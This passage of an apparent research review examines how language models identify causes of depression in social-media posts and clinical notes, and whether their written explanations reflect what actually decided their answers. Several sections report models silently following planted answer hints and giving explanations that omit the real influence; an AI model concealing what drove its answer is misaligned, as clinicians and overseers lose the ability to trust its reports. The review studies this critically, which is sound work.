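*CAMS* (Garg, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) presents 5,051 Reddit posts about depression and suicide, each labelled with a single cause. Three trained students assigned the labels, and a clinical psychologist and a rehabilitation counsellor checked them. The published counts for the six categories add up to 5,048, three fewer than the stated total.

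| Category | What it covers | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | No stated cause | 694 |
| Bias or abuse | Exclusion, body shaming, physical, sexual or emotional abuse | 351 |
| Jobs and careers | Unemployment, debt, bad managers, poor grades | 628 |
| Medication | Drugs and alcohol, side effects, serious illness | 623 |
| Relationships | Break-ups, fights, betrayal, bad parenting | 1,344 |
| Alienation | Worthlessness, meaninglessness, loneliness | 1,408 |

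When a post mentions several causes, the rules require annotators to choose the root cause or the one the writer emphasises most. In one example, the writer describes neglect by their parents from the age of 11, then a break-up, heavy drinking and prejudice about their weight. The label is "relationships", because of the parents. But the two criteria can conflict, for example when a writer says in half a sentence that a break-up started everything and then spends three paragraphs on drinking.

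The rules also cover posts about other people. If someone writes that a cousin became depressed after a car accident, the label is "no reason", because the writer gives no cause for any depression of their own.

"Alienation", the largest category, is the hardest to defend as a cause. Feeling worthless is a common symptom of depression, so the label often describes the condition rather than what led to it. In one published sample, the only evidence for the label is the phrase "Nothing is worth the effort". The dataset would count "no reason" as a wrong answer there, though it is defensible. The annotators had the same difficulty. For a post by someone who wanted to be alone and cry themselves to sleep, two of the three chose "no reason" even though the words suggested alienation.

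Garg and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.61 for the whole dataset and 0.73 for the 379 posts they used as a test set. Judging by how common each label is, chance agreement on the test posts would be about 19%, so a kappa of 0.73 means that two annotators chose the same cause about 78% of the time.

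The classifiers did much worse. The best of nine, a logistic regression, got 50.1% of the test posts right, followed by a neural network with 47.8%. Always answering "alienation" would have scored 24%. All nine did badly on "bias or abuse", where the highest F1 was 0.28. Posts such as "My friends are ignoring me" fit both that category and "relationships". Since two annotators disagreed on only about 22% of the test posts, ambiguity probably explains less than half of the classifiers' errors.

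Those classifiers are much simpler than current language models. In *AI as the Interpreter for Identifying Root Causes and Emotional Themes*, Saima R, Ahmed and O’Connor (2026) tested a language model on a similar task, although the model, Google's PaLM 2, is also far behind those of late 2026. They trained PaLM 2 on Reddit posts labelled with one of four causes, then compared it on 50 new posts with AutoML, a Google service that builds a classifier automatically. They took the majority view of three human raters as correct.

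| Cause chosen by the raters | Posts | PaLM 2 correct | AutoML correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and alcohol | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Early life | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Trauma and stress | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| Personality | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 40 | 34 |

The difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Both did well on drugs and alcohol, which people tend to mention explicitly, and both missed nearly half of the posts about personality, a category that includes low self-esteem and overthinking. The most common wrong answer was "early life", which accounted for 10 of the 26 errors, so the models may have predicted it too often.

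### Accompanying facts

One of the 50 posts came from a first-year high school student who was struggling with exams and considering suicide. All three raters chose "trauma and stress", but AutoML chose "early life". Saima R and colleagues think it was influenced by words such as "freshman" and "school". If so, it mistook an accompanying fact, the writer's age, for the cause. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the models returned only a label. Deleting "freshman" and running the classifier again would have been a simple check.

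Better evidence for this mechanism comes from outside medicine. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, wrote multiple-choice questions about 4,145 short passages. One question for each passage was about a cause or effect described in it. The wrong options were of four kinds: a true statement from the passage with no causal link to the question, a statement the passage doesn't support, one that contradicts the passage, and one that swaps cause and effect.

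Large models answered 87% to 94% of these questions correctly, compared with 95.8% for people. When Gemini 3 Flash was wrong, it chose the true but irrelevant statement 46% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B did so 55% of the time. Choosing at random among the four kinds of wrong answer would give 25%. In one example, a car crashes because its brakes fail, and the true but irrelevant statement is that the car was driving on Main Street.

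General knowledge is unlikely to explain these errors, because Li and colleagues kept only causes and effects that three advanced models did not connect without reading the passage. Mental-health posts are harder in this respect. Job loss often does lead to depression, so a model could be misled by that general knowledge as well as by the mention of a lost job in the post.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't help. Without examples in the prompt, it lowered accuracy on these questions by 1.5 to 3.7 points for all four large models that the researchers tested both ways. Listing the relevant passages separately in the prompt raised accuracy by about 3 points, but people had picked those passages by hand.

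The models made different errors on what-if questions about the same passages. Without examples, the large models answered 62% to 73% of these questions correctly, and about half of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers were statements that the passage didn't support. A prompt that asks a model to imagine alternatives, like the one in ProMind-LLM, could therefore reduce distraction by irrelevant facts but introduce invented ones.

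A more direct remedy is to restrict what counts as a cause. *Why Are We Lonely?* (2026) describes a prompt for classifying the causes of loneliness in online posts. The prompt limits the model to current, explicitly stated causes and forbids assumptions beyond the text. This raised precision but lowered recall. For example, the model now missed people who had no time or energy to see friends, because they seldom gave this as the reason for their loneliness. The researchers had to add a rule for that case, and another because the model confused being unable to relate to people with lacking emotional closeness. Such rules can only fix errors that someone has already noticed.

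### Whose experience, and when

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection*, checked the steps of a model's reasoning separately. They took 3,132 tweets, half labelled as showing depression, and kept only those whose original annotators had been confident of the label. Psychology professionals and trained graduate students then recorded whether each writer was describing their own mental state and which of the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, were present.

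Five small open-weight models answered the same ten questions and then classified the tweet as showing depression or not. The prompt included reasoning steps, a self-check and two worked examples, one of which used the word "depression" about someone else.

| Model | Depression (F1) | All nine symptoms right | Symptoms and depression right | All eleven answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6 | 54.3% | 51.3% | 39.5% |
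| Mistral-Nemo | 87.2 | 40.0% | 37.5% | 25.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.4 | 28.2% | 26.1% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 51.7% | 49.4% | 35.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.1 | 43.2% | 40.6% | 30.6% |

The models were much better at the final label than at the whole analysis. Formatting explains some of the gap, because Mistral followed the required format only 66% of the time. However, Llama, Qwen and Yi followed it at least 95% of the time.

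The last two columns show how often the models misjudged whose state a tweet described. Among tweets where Llama got the symptoms and the depression label right, it misjudged this 23% of the time (11.8 of 51.3 points). The other models did so 25% to 33% of the time. About 13% of the tweets did not describe the writer's own state, so always answering that they did would have been right 87% of the time. None of the five models scored above 85.3 on this question. The paper doesn't report the two kinds of error separately, so the models may also have failed to recognise writers who were describing themselves.

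The self-check had little effect. Only 34 responses gave more than one answer to the same question, and revision made only two of those fully correct.

Models make a similar error about time when they confuse past symptoms with current ones. In the study by Supranes and colleagues, training on label-changing edits helped a model distinguish the two. Edits that change who is ill could plausibly reduce errors in posts about brothers and cousins.

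### Posts with and without depression words

Shao and colleagues also divided the tweets by whether they contained a word such as "depressed" or "depression". False positives were more common in tweets with such a word, and false negatives were more common in tweets without one. These words do help predict depression in this collection. They appeared in 73% of the tweets that showed depression and 22% of the others, so the presence of one multiplies the odds that a tweet shows depression by about 3.3. But the word isn't evidence when the writer is discussing a friend or a documentary, and many depressed people never use it.

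The researchers then tried to improve Llama by training it further on model-written answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate answers that were right on all eleven questions. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned from pairs of answers to prefer the right one to the wrong one. They tested the results on 1,082 hard tweets, on which all five original models had made at least one mistake. The table shows the versions trained on answers that were right at the first attempt.

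| Version of Llama | False positives, with depression words | False positives, without | False negatives, with depression words | False negatives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 32% | 10% | 33% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 13% | 5% | 39% |
| DPO | 42% | 6% | 8% | 51% |

DPO improved the overall results. F1 for depression rose from 75.0 to 83.5, and the share of tweets with all eleven answers right rose from zero to 22%. But the model's decisions seem to have followed the depression words more closely. The gap in false-positive rates between tweets with and without these words grew from 24 to 36 points, and the odds ratio rose from 2.7 to about 11. The model also missed half of the depressed writers who used none of these words, up from a third.

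That last figure matters for a screening service because people who don't call themselves depressed may be the ones it most needs to find. The training data consisted of answers that at least one of the small models had got right. If those models mostly succeeded on tweets where depression words matched the label, the training would have reinforced the association between the two. The obvious next step would be to add depressed tweets without depression words, and tweets that use those words about other people.

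### Right evidence, wrong conclusion

The same study roughly measures how often a model finds the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. When Llama identified all nine symptoms correctly, it got the depression label wrong only 5.5% of the time (3.0 of 54.3 points). For the other models, the figure was between 4% and 7%. Most of the difficulty in these tweets was in identifying the symptoms. Choosing the label was fairly easy, however, because one symptom, feeling down, was present in 92% of the depressed tweets and about 10% of the others.

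Grading severity may be harder. Patil and Gedhu (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini sort 3,553 posts into four levels of depression in *Cognitive-Mental-LLM*. About 73% of the posts belonged to the lowest level, but with chain-of-thought the model classified only 52.7% correctly. Even if it got every higher-level post wrong, at least 20% of all the posts must have been lowest-level posts that it rated as more severe. Adding solved examples raised accuracy to 64.2%, still below the 73% it would have scored by always choosing the lowest level. These results don't show whether the model misread the posts or read them correctly and set the threshold for the higher levels too low.

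Models have more trouble with long chains of inference, at least in puzzles. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a non-clinical test, has 1,200 yes-or-no questions about made-up events such as "Ziklo" and "Blaf", so that models can't rely on what they already know. Each question describes which events cause which others, then asks whether the last one would happen if an earlier one did not. With a plain prompt, most models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

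The researchers also tried a causal chain-of-thought prompt, in which the model writes out the causal graph, identifies the type of question, gathers the known facts and then works out the answer. The prompt clearly helped GPT-4o, which rose from 52.8% to 75.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, which rose from 51.9% to 74.2%. The researchers conclude that it did not significantly improve performance, which is true of GPT-3.5 (50.6% to 49.1%) and roughly true of Gemini 1.5 Flash (68.0% to 71.0%).

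With this prompt, 86% of the remaining errors occurred in the inference and only 12% in the causal relationships the model extracted. In one published example, the absence of "Druk" causes "Plog". The model correctly worked out that Druk would not happen, then wrongly concluded that Plog would not happen either. It carried this mistake through four more events and answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

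Chen and colleagues then gave the models worked examples and a stricter procedure, in which they calculate one event at a time and recheck every value at the end. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 89.4%. In a sample of 50 errors, the share due to inference fell to 46%, while wrong causal relationships made up 50%. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

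Few forum posts require five or more steps of deduction, so the 86% figure is a poor guide to mental-health classification. The negation error is more relevant, because a patient whose mood falls when she stops her medication presents the same kind of problem as Druk and Plog in a single step.

### Checking an explanation against a hypothesis

Wickramasinghe and Ambegoda, in *Commonsense-Driven Symbolic ReAct-NLI Prompting (CSR-NLI)*, tried to prevent wrong causes with a logical check. Their method is neuro-symbolic, meaning that it combines a language model with explicit logical relations. It has four steps:

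1. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads a message and writes a common-sense hypothesis about it.
2. The model writes an explanation of the cause and chooses one of the six CAMS categories.
3. The method decides whether the explanation and category follow from the hypothesis, contradict it or do neither.
4. If they don't agree with the hypothesis, the model revises its explanation until they do.

To test this, the researchers had five language models rate the explanations from 0 to 100 and compared the scores with ratings of the reasons the CAMS annotators gave for the same posts.

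| Model giving the rating | CAMS annotators' reasons | CSR-NLI explanations | Cases where CSR-NLI scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.4 | 92.1 | 13% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.7 | 82.1 | 6% |
| Allam-2-7B | 76.1 | 84.6 | 11% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7 | 87.1 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 59.2 | 84.1 | 13% |

The generated explanations scored higher with every rater, but this is weak evidence that they named the right cause. The annotators had only picked out key words and phrases, such as "hate my job, feel like failure, really lonely", and a full sentence will look more coherent than a list of phrases even if it gives the wrong cause. The raters also disagreed widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the annotators' phrases 83 points on average and GPT-4 Turbo gave them 36, a difference about as large as the biggest improvement in the table.

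The paper does not report how often CSR-NLI chose the correct CAMS category, so its performance can't be compared with the logistic regression's 50.1%. In *Neuro Symbolic AI for Assessing Employee Mental Health*, the thesis behind the method, Wickramasinghe (2025) acknowledges that the evaluation relied mainly on scores from models, which may be biased.

The design also has a weakness, because the check compares the explanation with a hypothesis that the same model wrote. Suppose the hypothesis for the invented post about the man who started drinking after a break-up is that alcohol is making him depressed. An explanation that gives alcohol as the cause will pass, while a correct one that gives the break-up as the cause may go back for revision. Checking each explanation against the text of the post would be safer.

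### How much of the error is ambiguity

Some of these apparent errors are cases where people also disagree. In the study by Saima R and colleagues, a domain expert, a trained annotator and a layperson each labeled the cause in the posts. Any two of them chose the same cause for roughly 77% to 84% of the posts (kappa 0.68 to 0.78). PaLM 2 agreed with individual raters on about 78% to 83% (kappa 0.70 to 0.76), so by this measure it disagreed with people about as often as they disagreed with each other. AutoML did slightly worse, with a kappa of 0.62 to 0.72.

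For example, a mother wrote in one post that she had lost her motivation during her second pregnancy three years earlier and had since given up a job, and she called herself "mentally weak". Two raters chose "trauma and stress" as the cause, and the third chose "personality". PaLM 2 agreed with the third rater, so its answer counted as wrong.

PaLM 2's ten errors may not all have been of this kind. If a small group of ambiguous posts caused most of the errors, the two models should often have failed on the same posts. The published counts imply that both were wrong on only four posts, and about three would be expected if their errors were unrelated. With 50 posts this is weak evidence, but it suggests that each model also made mistakes of its own. A better test would count how many of a model's wrong answers match a dissenting rater's choice.

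How researchers select posts also affects how much ambiguity remains. Saima R and colleagues excluded posts with several competing causes when selecting their 800 labelled posts, and the original annotators reached a kappa of 0.87. This makes the training data cleaner but removes the posts in which a model has to choose among causes. In the depression study, the original annotators were confident of every label, yet the five models scored only 78 to 87 on the final decision, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of those errors.

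## Whether the model's stated reasons decided its answer

A clinician who reads a model's reasoning may take a sound argument as proof that causal prompting worked. Wu and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning made most models less accurate on clinical text, still credit it with making them easier to interpret. But a model can write a good clinical argument for a label that a cue has settled. Take an invented note:

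"Two beers a night. Past issues with dependence. Here about a sprained wrist."

Suppose the prompt warns the model not to infer one behaviour from another, such as drug use from drinking. The model answers "past drug use" and explains that the note documents past dependence, without mentioning beer. If deleting the line about beer changes the answer to "none or unknown", that line was decisive, so the warning failed even though the explanation appears to follow it.

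### Omissions and false attributions

To test an explanation, a researcher removes or changes one detail in the text, runs the model again, and compares the effect with the reasons the model gave. An omission is an influence that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the beer. A false attribution is a stated reason that had no influence on the answer. (It is an error about the model's own answer, whereas a misattributed cause is an error about the patient.)

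| | The model gives the detail as a reason | The model doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the detail changes the answer | Faithful | Omission |
| Removing the detail changes nothing | False attribution | Faithful |

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, replace these yes-or-no categories with two quantities for each detail C:

effect of C = average KL(answers after the edit ‖ answers before it),

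mention rate of C = share of explanations that present C as a reason.

The faithfulness score is the correlation, across all the details in a case, between the size of a detail's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cite it. On 30 MedQA cases, with 50 responses to each version of a case, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The margins of error are too wide to rank the three models.

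One case describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, refuses food and insists that she is fat. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any detail on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Claude seems to have left out an influential detail and cited one that mattered little. However, the same sentence describes her as alert and oriented and as anorexic, and an edit that disturbed both facts would exaggerate the effect of her mental state.

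### Removing the reasons a model gives

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether six models' answers depended on the clinical concepts they cited. Each model answered 150 MedQA questions and listed the concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Deleting a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time, and less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). The researchers conclude that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

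The same study contains a reason for doubt. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each question three times, which is close to the baseline that Yang and colleagues recommend.

| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
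| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

In three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as deleting a stated reason. This is a strict baseline, because a paraphrase alters more text than a deletion. Even so, many of the changes counted as proof that a stated reason decided the answer may have been ordinary instability. That would also explain why wrong answers seemed to have better explanations, since models tend to have lower confidence in their wrong answers and any edit is more likely to change them.

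In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o mini attributed a newborn's condition to DiGeorge syndrome. The researchers count the baby's heart defect as a real reason for that answer because the answer changed when they deleted the defect from the case. But the answer also changed after one of the three paraphrases, which kept the defect, so the deletion may not have caused the first change.

Redundant evidence causes the opposite error. When several findings support the same answer, deleting any one of them may not change the answer, and the test would then count good reasons as false attributions. Correct answers probably have such overlapping support more often than wrong ones.

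*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each reasoning step, the model had to quote the words in the question that it relied on, and the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time. This changed the answer for about 10% of the steps. The researchers write that blanking out steps "improved predictions more often than it harmed them", but this compares the rate at which wrong answers were corrected with the rate at which right answers were spoiled. GPT-5 had 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Average accuracy fell slightly in all three models.

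### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers can more easily show that a model's stated reasons omit an influence when they add that influence themselves. Afolabi and colleagues took 100 questions and added a line to each saying that a particular option was correct. When the line named a wrong option, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. These effects are far too large for instability in the models' answers to explain.

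GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of these cases but still chose the wrong option 80% of the time, so mentioning the hint did not keep the model from following it. A hint is an extreme case, since a user who states the answer may seem to be asking the model to accept it, whereas a clinical note that mentions beer does not state that the patient uses drugs. But the result shows that an explanation can leave out even a very strong influence.

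### A perturbation audit of medical reasoning

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. The test covered 14 models, four sets of medical questions and 30 kinds of edit, and produced about 364,000 responses. Thirteen of the edits changed the question, for example by reversing a finding ("reports fever" to "does not report fever"), swapping "mild" and "severe", or changing the patient's age or sex. The other 17 changed the model's own reasoning partway through.

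After each edit to a finding, a severity word or the patient's age or sex, the researchers checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the changed detail and whether the answer changed. The table covers only the 11 open-weight models because the researchers did not save the three commercial models' reasoning. Two of the table's four figures can be calculated from the others by subtraction.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
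|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one example, the researchers changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

The 72.9% figure is harder to interpret. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them both agreed that the edit had not clearly made the original answer wrong. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, so the only evidence against the models is that their reasoning didn't mention the change. If the diagnosis was obvious, good reasoning might also not mention an edit that made the patient ten years older or changed a man to a woman. Causal prompting is supposed to make models ignore an irrelevant change of sex, but the audit counts ignoring it as a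 sign that the reasoning is disconnected from the question.

The cases where the answer changed but the explanation didn't mention the new detail are more worrying, because the explanation could have omitted the real reason. Some of these changes must come from instability, since the models changed their answers almost as often after harmless edits, with the published scores implying a difference of no more than about 8 percentage points for any model. But of the 75 changed answers the clinicians examined, both judged 10 harmful, including one where a new age or sex led the model to classify a case that looked like sepsis as non-urgent.

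A low score on the audit's main measure isn't necessarily good either. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model ignored the edit in only 51% of cases, but this was mainly because in 36% it changed its answer without mentioning the new detail.

The second test is more relevant to causal prompting. The researchers cut the reasoning short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a key word or inserted an irrelevant sentence, then had each model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 points of their original score. If a model reaches the same answer from damaged reasoning, better reasoning may not change the answer either. However, the question was still in the prompt, so the model could have solved it without relying on the damaged reasoning. The test shows that the model didn't need the written steps, but it may still have used them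 when they were intact.

Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't determine the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did. Their experiments give much stronger evidence that the models' reasoning was decorative than that it was unfaithful. Most of the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

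### Faulty explanations when identifying patient groups

Explanations can also be obviously wrong. Yadav, Maughan and Subbian (2025), in *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors for Complex Computational Phenotyping*, studied three small models that classified intensive-care patients. Each model read a list of events from a patient's record and sorted the patient into one of eight groups by the breathing support received, such as a tube in the windpipe, a mask, high-flow oxygen through the nose, or certain sequences of these.

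The researchers looked for three kinds of error:

- An incorrect explanation contains a conclusion that doesn't follow, such as "The patient was not intubated so the final classification is IMV Only." IMV is ventilation through a tube, so it requires intubation.
- A restoration error is a mistake that the model later corrects without acknowledging it.
- An unfaithful shortcut is an illogical justification for a correct answer that the model presents as if it were sound.

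A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters gave an incorrect explanation in 30 of 100 responses when the prompt asked no reasoning questions. The researchers found 6 restoration errors and 5 shortcuts among 100 correct answers.

These error rates depend heavily on who reads the responses. For a revised version of the paper, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025) had two reviewers read responses to 80 patient descriptions in three separate trials. Agreement between the reviewers was generally low, although both had helped define the errors. Some comparisons between models also changed. Biased prompts affected DeepSeek's accuracy least in the first version, but Phi-4 was about as steady in the second. Every kind of error appeared in all three models in both versions.

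Reading a model's justification can reveal a bad argument but not what determined the answer, because the quality of the argument doesn't show whether it names the evidence the model used. The most useful finding is that the models often took any mention of a ventilator or its settings as proof of a tube. Reviewers could recognise this mistake in the text, since patients with masks can have such records too. Ventilator settings may therefore act as a cue for intubation, much as alcohol does for drug use. Deleting the settings and running the model again would show whether they do.

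### Changing only the pronouns

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) checked whether the reasoning changed with the patient's gender when the clinical facts stayed the same. They made three versions of each of 2,000 medical questions, using the original pronouns, those of the opposite gender, and "they". Physicians had marked the decisive findings in each case, and the researchers also made copies with one finding deleted. This gave about 23,000 questions per version, or 69,000 in all.

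GPT-4.1 answered all of them. Software then compared the meaning of its reasoning across versions, on a scale where scores near 1 indicate almost the same meaning. Average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.86 for each pair of versions, and about 5% of pairs scored below 0.73. The researchers read a sample of pairs near that lower level and found four kinds of shift:

- The model treated a different finding as decisive.
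- It put the steps or possible diagnoses in a different order.
- It added or dropped a test or treatment.
- It sounded more or less certain.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that assumptions about gender appear to influence the reasoning even when the diagnosis stays the same. The study can't establish this because it has no baseline for repeated runs. GPT-4.1 might produce reasoning with a similarity of 0.85 even if it answered the same question twice. The clinical findings they link to these shifts include gestational age, hirsutism and a history of breast cancer. A patient's sex can matter clinically in such cases, so some of the shifts may be reasonable.

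Stable reasoning wouldn't prove faithfulness. A model that relied on gender could choose different diagnoses for a man and a woman but give the same explanation for both. The similarity score would be close to perfect even though neither explanation mentioned gender, which decided the answer.

### Training the explanation itself

Developers can also use counterfactual answers to train a model to report its influences. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, do this with a method called CREDIT. The model answers a question that comes with outside information, such as a user's suggestion, and ends with a line stating what it relied on. The researchers then remove the suggestion and ask the question four more times. If c is the number of these four answers that match the suggestion anyway, they label the suggestion as follows:

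- It was influential if the model's original answer matched it and c is 0 or 1.
- It was not influential if the original answer didn't match it, or if c is 3 or 4.
- Otherwise the case is unclear, and they leave it out.

They then rewrite only the last line of the model's response to name the suggestion if it influenced the answer, or to read "none" if it did not. They train the model on its own reasoning and answer followed by the corrected line, so no human has to label anything. The training questions come from trivia, school exams and general-knowledge tests. The outside information is a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, the output of a software tool or another AI's answer.

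The main measure is balanced accuracy,

1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate)/2,

which is 0.5 for a model that always credits the suggestion, never credits it or guesses. Eleven frontier models, including GPT-5.5, scored between 0.50 and 0.66 without this training. Nine of them credited influential suggestions in at most 31% of cases. The table shows four smaller models before and after CREDIT.

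| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions | Correct answers despite a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 59% → 57% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 67% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 23% → 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 40% → 40% |

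The last column shows that wrong suggestions misled the models about as often after training as before. DeepSeek-R1-7B still answered only 23% of questions correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 78% when it was right. This is expected, because the training signal corrects the model's statement about its answer and not the answer itself. Zhou and colleagues say that their method makes the influence of suggestions visible but does not reduce it.

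The gain in balanced accuracy also needs qualifying because a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would score between 0.76 and 0.89 without any training. Among answers that match the suggestion, it is harder to tell which depended on it and which only agreed with it. On this task, CREDIT raised balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.64 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1-7B. The simple rule can't achieve any of these gains because it credits the suggestion in all these answers.

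The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final statement, so a clinician who saw only the label and a short justification would not have benefited from the improvement.

Across several kinds of outside information, the trained Qwen3-8B still made attribution errors in 339 of 2,121 responses. The researchers read 50 false attributions and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model credited information it hadn't needed, and in 32 of the omissions, it presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. When the model's reasoning included a draft, the final line contradicted it 26% of the time, up from 2% before training.

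Training on one kind of information can lower a model's accuracy on others. Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its balanced accuracy on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on all four kinds helped with some new kinds, but balanced accuracy on notes in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) rose only from 0.62 to 0.63.

Free-form explanations seem harder to improve than a fixed final line. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters improved from 59% to 68% at recognising when a planted hint had changed its answer, but an 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained explanations misled strong models that used them to predict the effects of edits, because the explanations confidently named changes that often made no difference.

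CREDIT has not been tested on clinical notes, where the influence would usually be part of the record rather than a suggestion from outside. A hospital could run its model on each note with and without the line about alcohol, then train it to report when the line had changed the label. Since the method transfers unevenly, the model might still fail to report a cue that was missing from its training. If a cue is known and an editor can remove it reliably, running the model on the edited note is a more dependable check, and training the model to report the cue mainly saves those extra runs. Even if the model correctly reported that it had relied on the mention of alcohol, the wrong label would remain until someone acted on the report.

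## Training and prompting compared across studies

Most experiments test either training or prompting. Three studies published in 2026 tested both on the same clinical text, which makes the comparison fairer. However, all three fine-tuned models on existing text, without counterfactual edits, and none of their prompts warned the model about a spurious cue.

### Biased language in clinical notes

In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues had models judge whether a word in a note was stigmatizing, privileging (approving) or neutral. They listed 55 loaded words, such as "difficult" and "compliant", and extracted short passages around them. Three clinicians labelled 1,015 passages from delivery notes at a New York hospital and 275 from MIMIC-IV. For the macro-F1 results in the table below, the researchers used only New York passages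 to train the models and to choose the instructions and examples for the prompts.

| Model and method | New York | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron (0.3B parameters), fine-tuned | 0.957 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.953 | 0.557 |
| Med42-8B, fine-tuned | 0.940 | 0.584 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, plain prompt | 0.339 | 0.351 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt that names the loaded word | 0.778 | 0.599 |
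| Llama-3.3-70B, optimised prompt with examples | 0.835 | 0.592 |
| Med42-70B, optimised prompt with examples | 0.870 | 0.618 |

Fine-tuning clearly beat prompting on the New York notes, but most of its advantage disappeared on MIMIC-IV, where the fine-tuned Llama and Med42 models scored below the best prompted 70B models. Only GatorTron scored higher, and its margin of error overlaps with theirs.

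The outside test was hard for the fine-tuned models because nearly a quarter of its passages (65 of 275) centred on words missing from the training data. Landi and colleagues took five MIMIC-IV passages for each of the 55 words, 13 of which never occurred in the New York delivery notes.

Other words changed meaning between datasets. In the New York data, "difficult" could neutrally describe a birth ("difficult extraction"), while in MIMIC-IV it could describe a patient ("difficult historian") and was stigmatizing. Every New York passage with "angry" was stigmatizing, so a model could have learned to classify passages by that word alone. That would be the kind of spurious correlation that counterfactual edits are meant to break, but the study didn't test for it.

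The researchers also trained models on MIMIC-IV and tested them on the New York notes. The best model's score fell from 0.80 to 0.71, and they attribute the small size of this drop to the wider mix of specialties in MIMIC-IV.

### Stigmatizing terms in addiction care

Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, prompted and fine-tuned the same model, Llama-3-8B, to identify whether an intensive-care note contained stigmatizing language about substance use, such as "alcohol abuse". Model size therefore can't explain the difference between the prompting and fine-tuning results.

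A model could do well on this dataset just by spotting keywords. The researchers searched MIMIC-III for a list of keywords and found 42,641 notes that contained at least one. They labelled 90% of these notes as stigmatizing. In the rest, the keyword was harmless, as in a "junky" cough or a quotation from the patient. The researchers then added 34,463 notes with none of the keywords and labelled them all as non-stigmatizing.

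A harder subset of the test set contains only notes with a listed term, so the presence of a term doesn't help classify them. The prompted model in this table was given guidelines on stigmatizing language. The scores are again macro-F1.

| Method | All test notes | Only notes with a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.970 | 0.896 |
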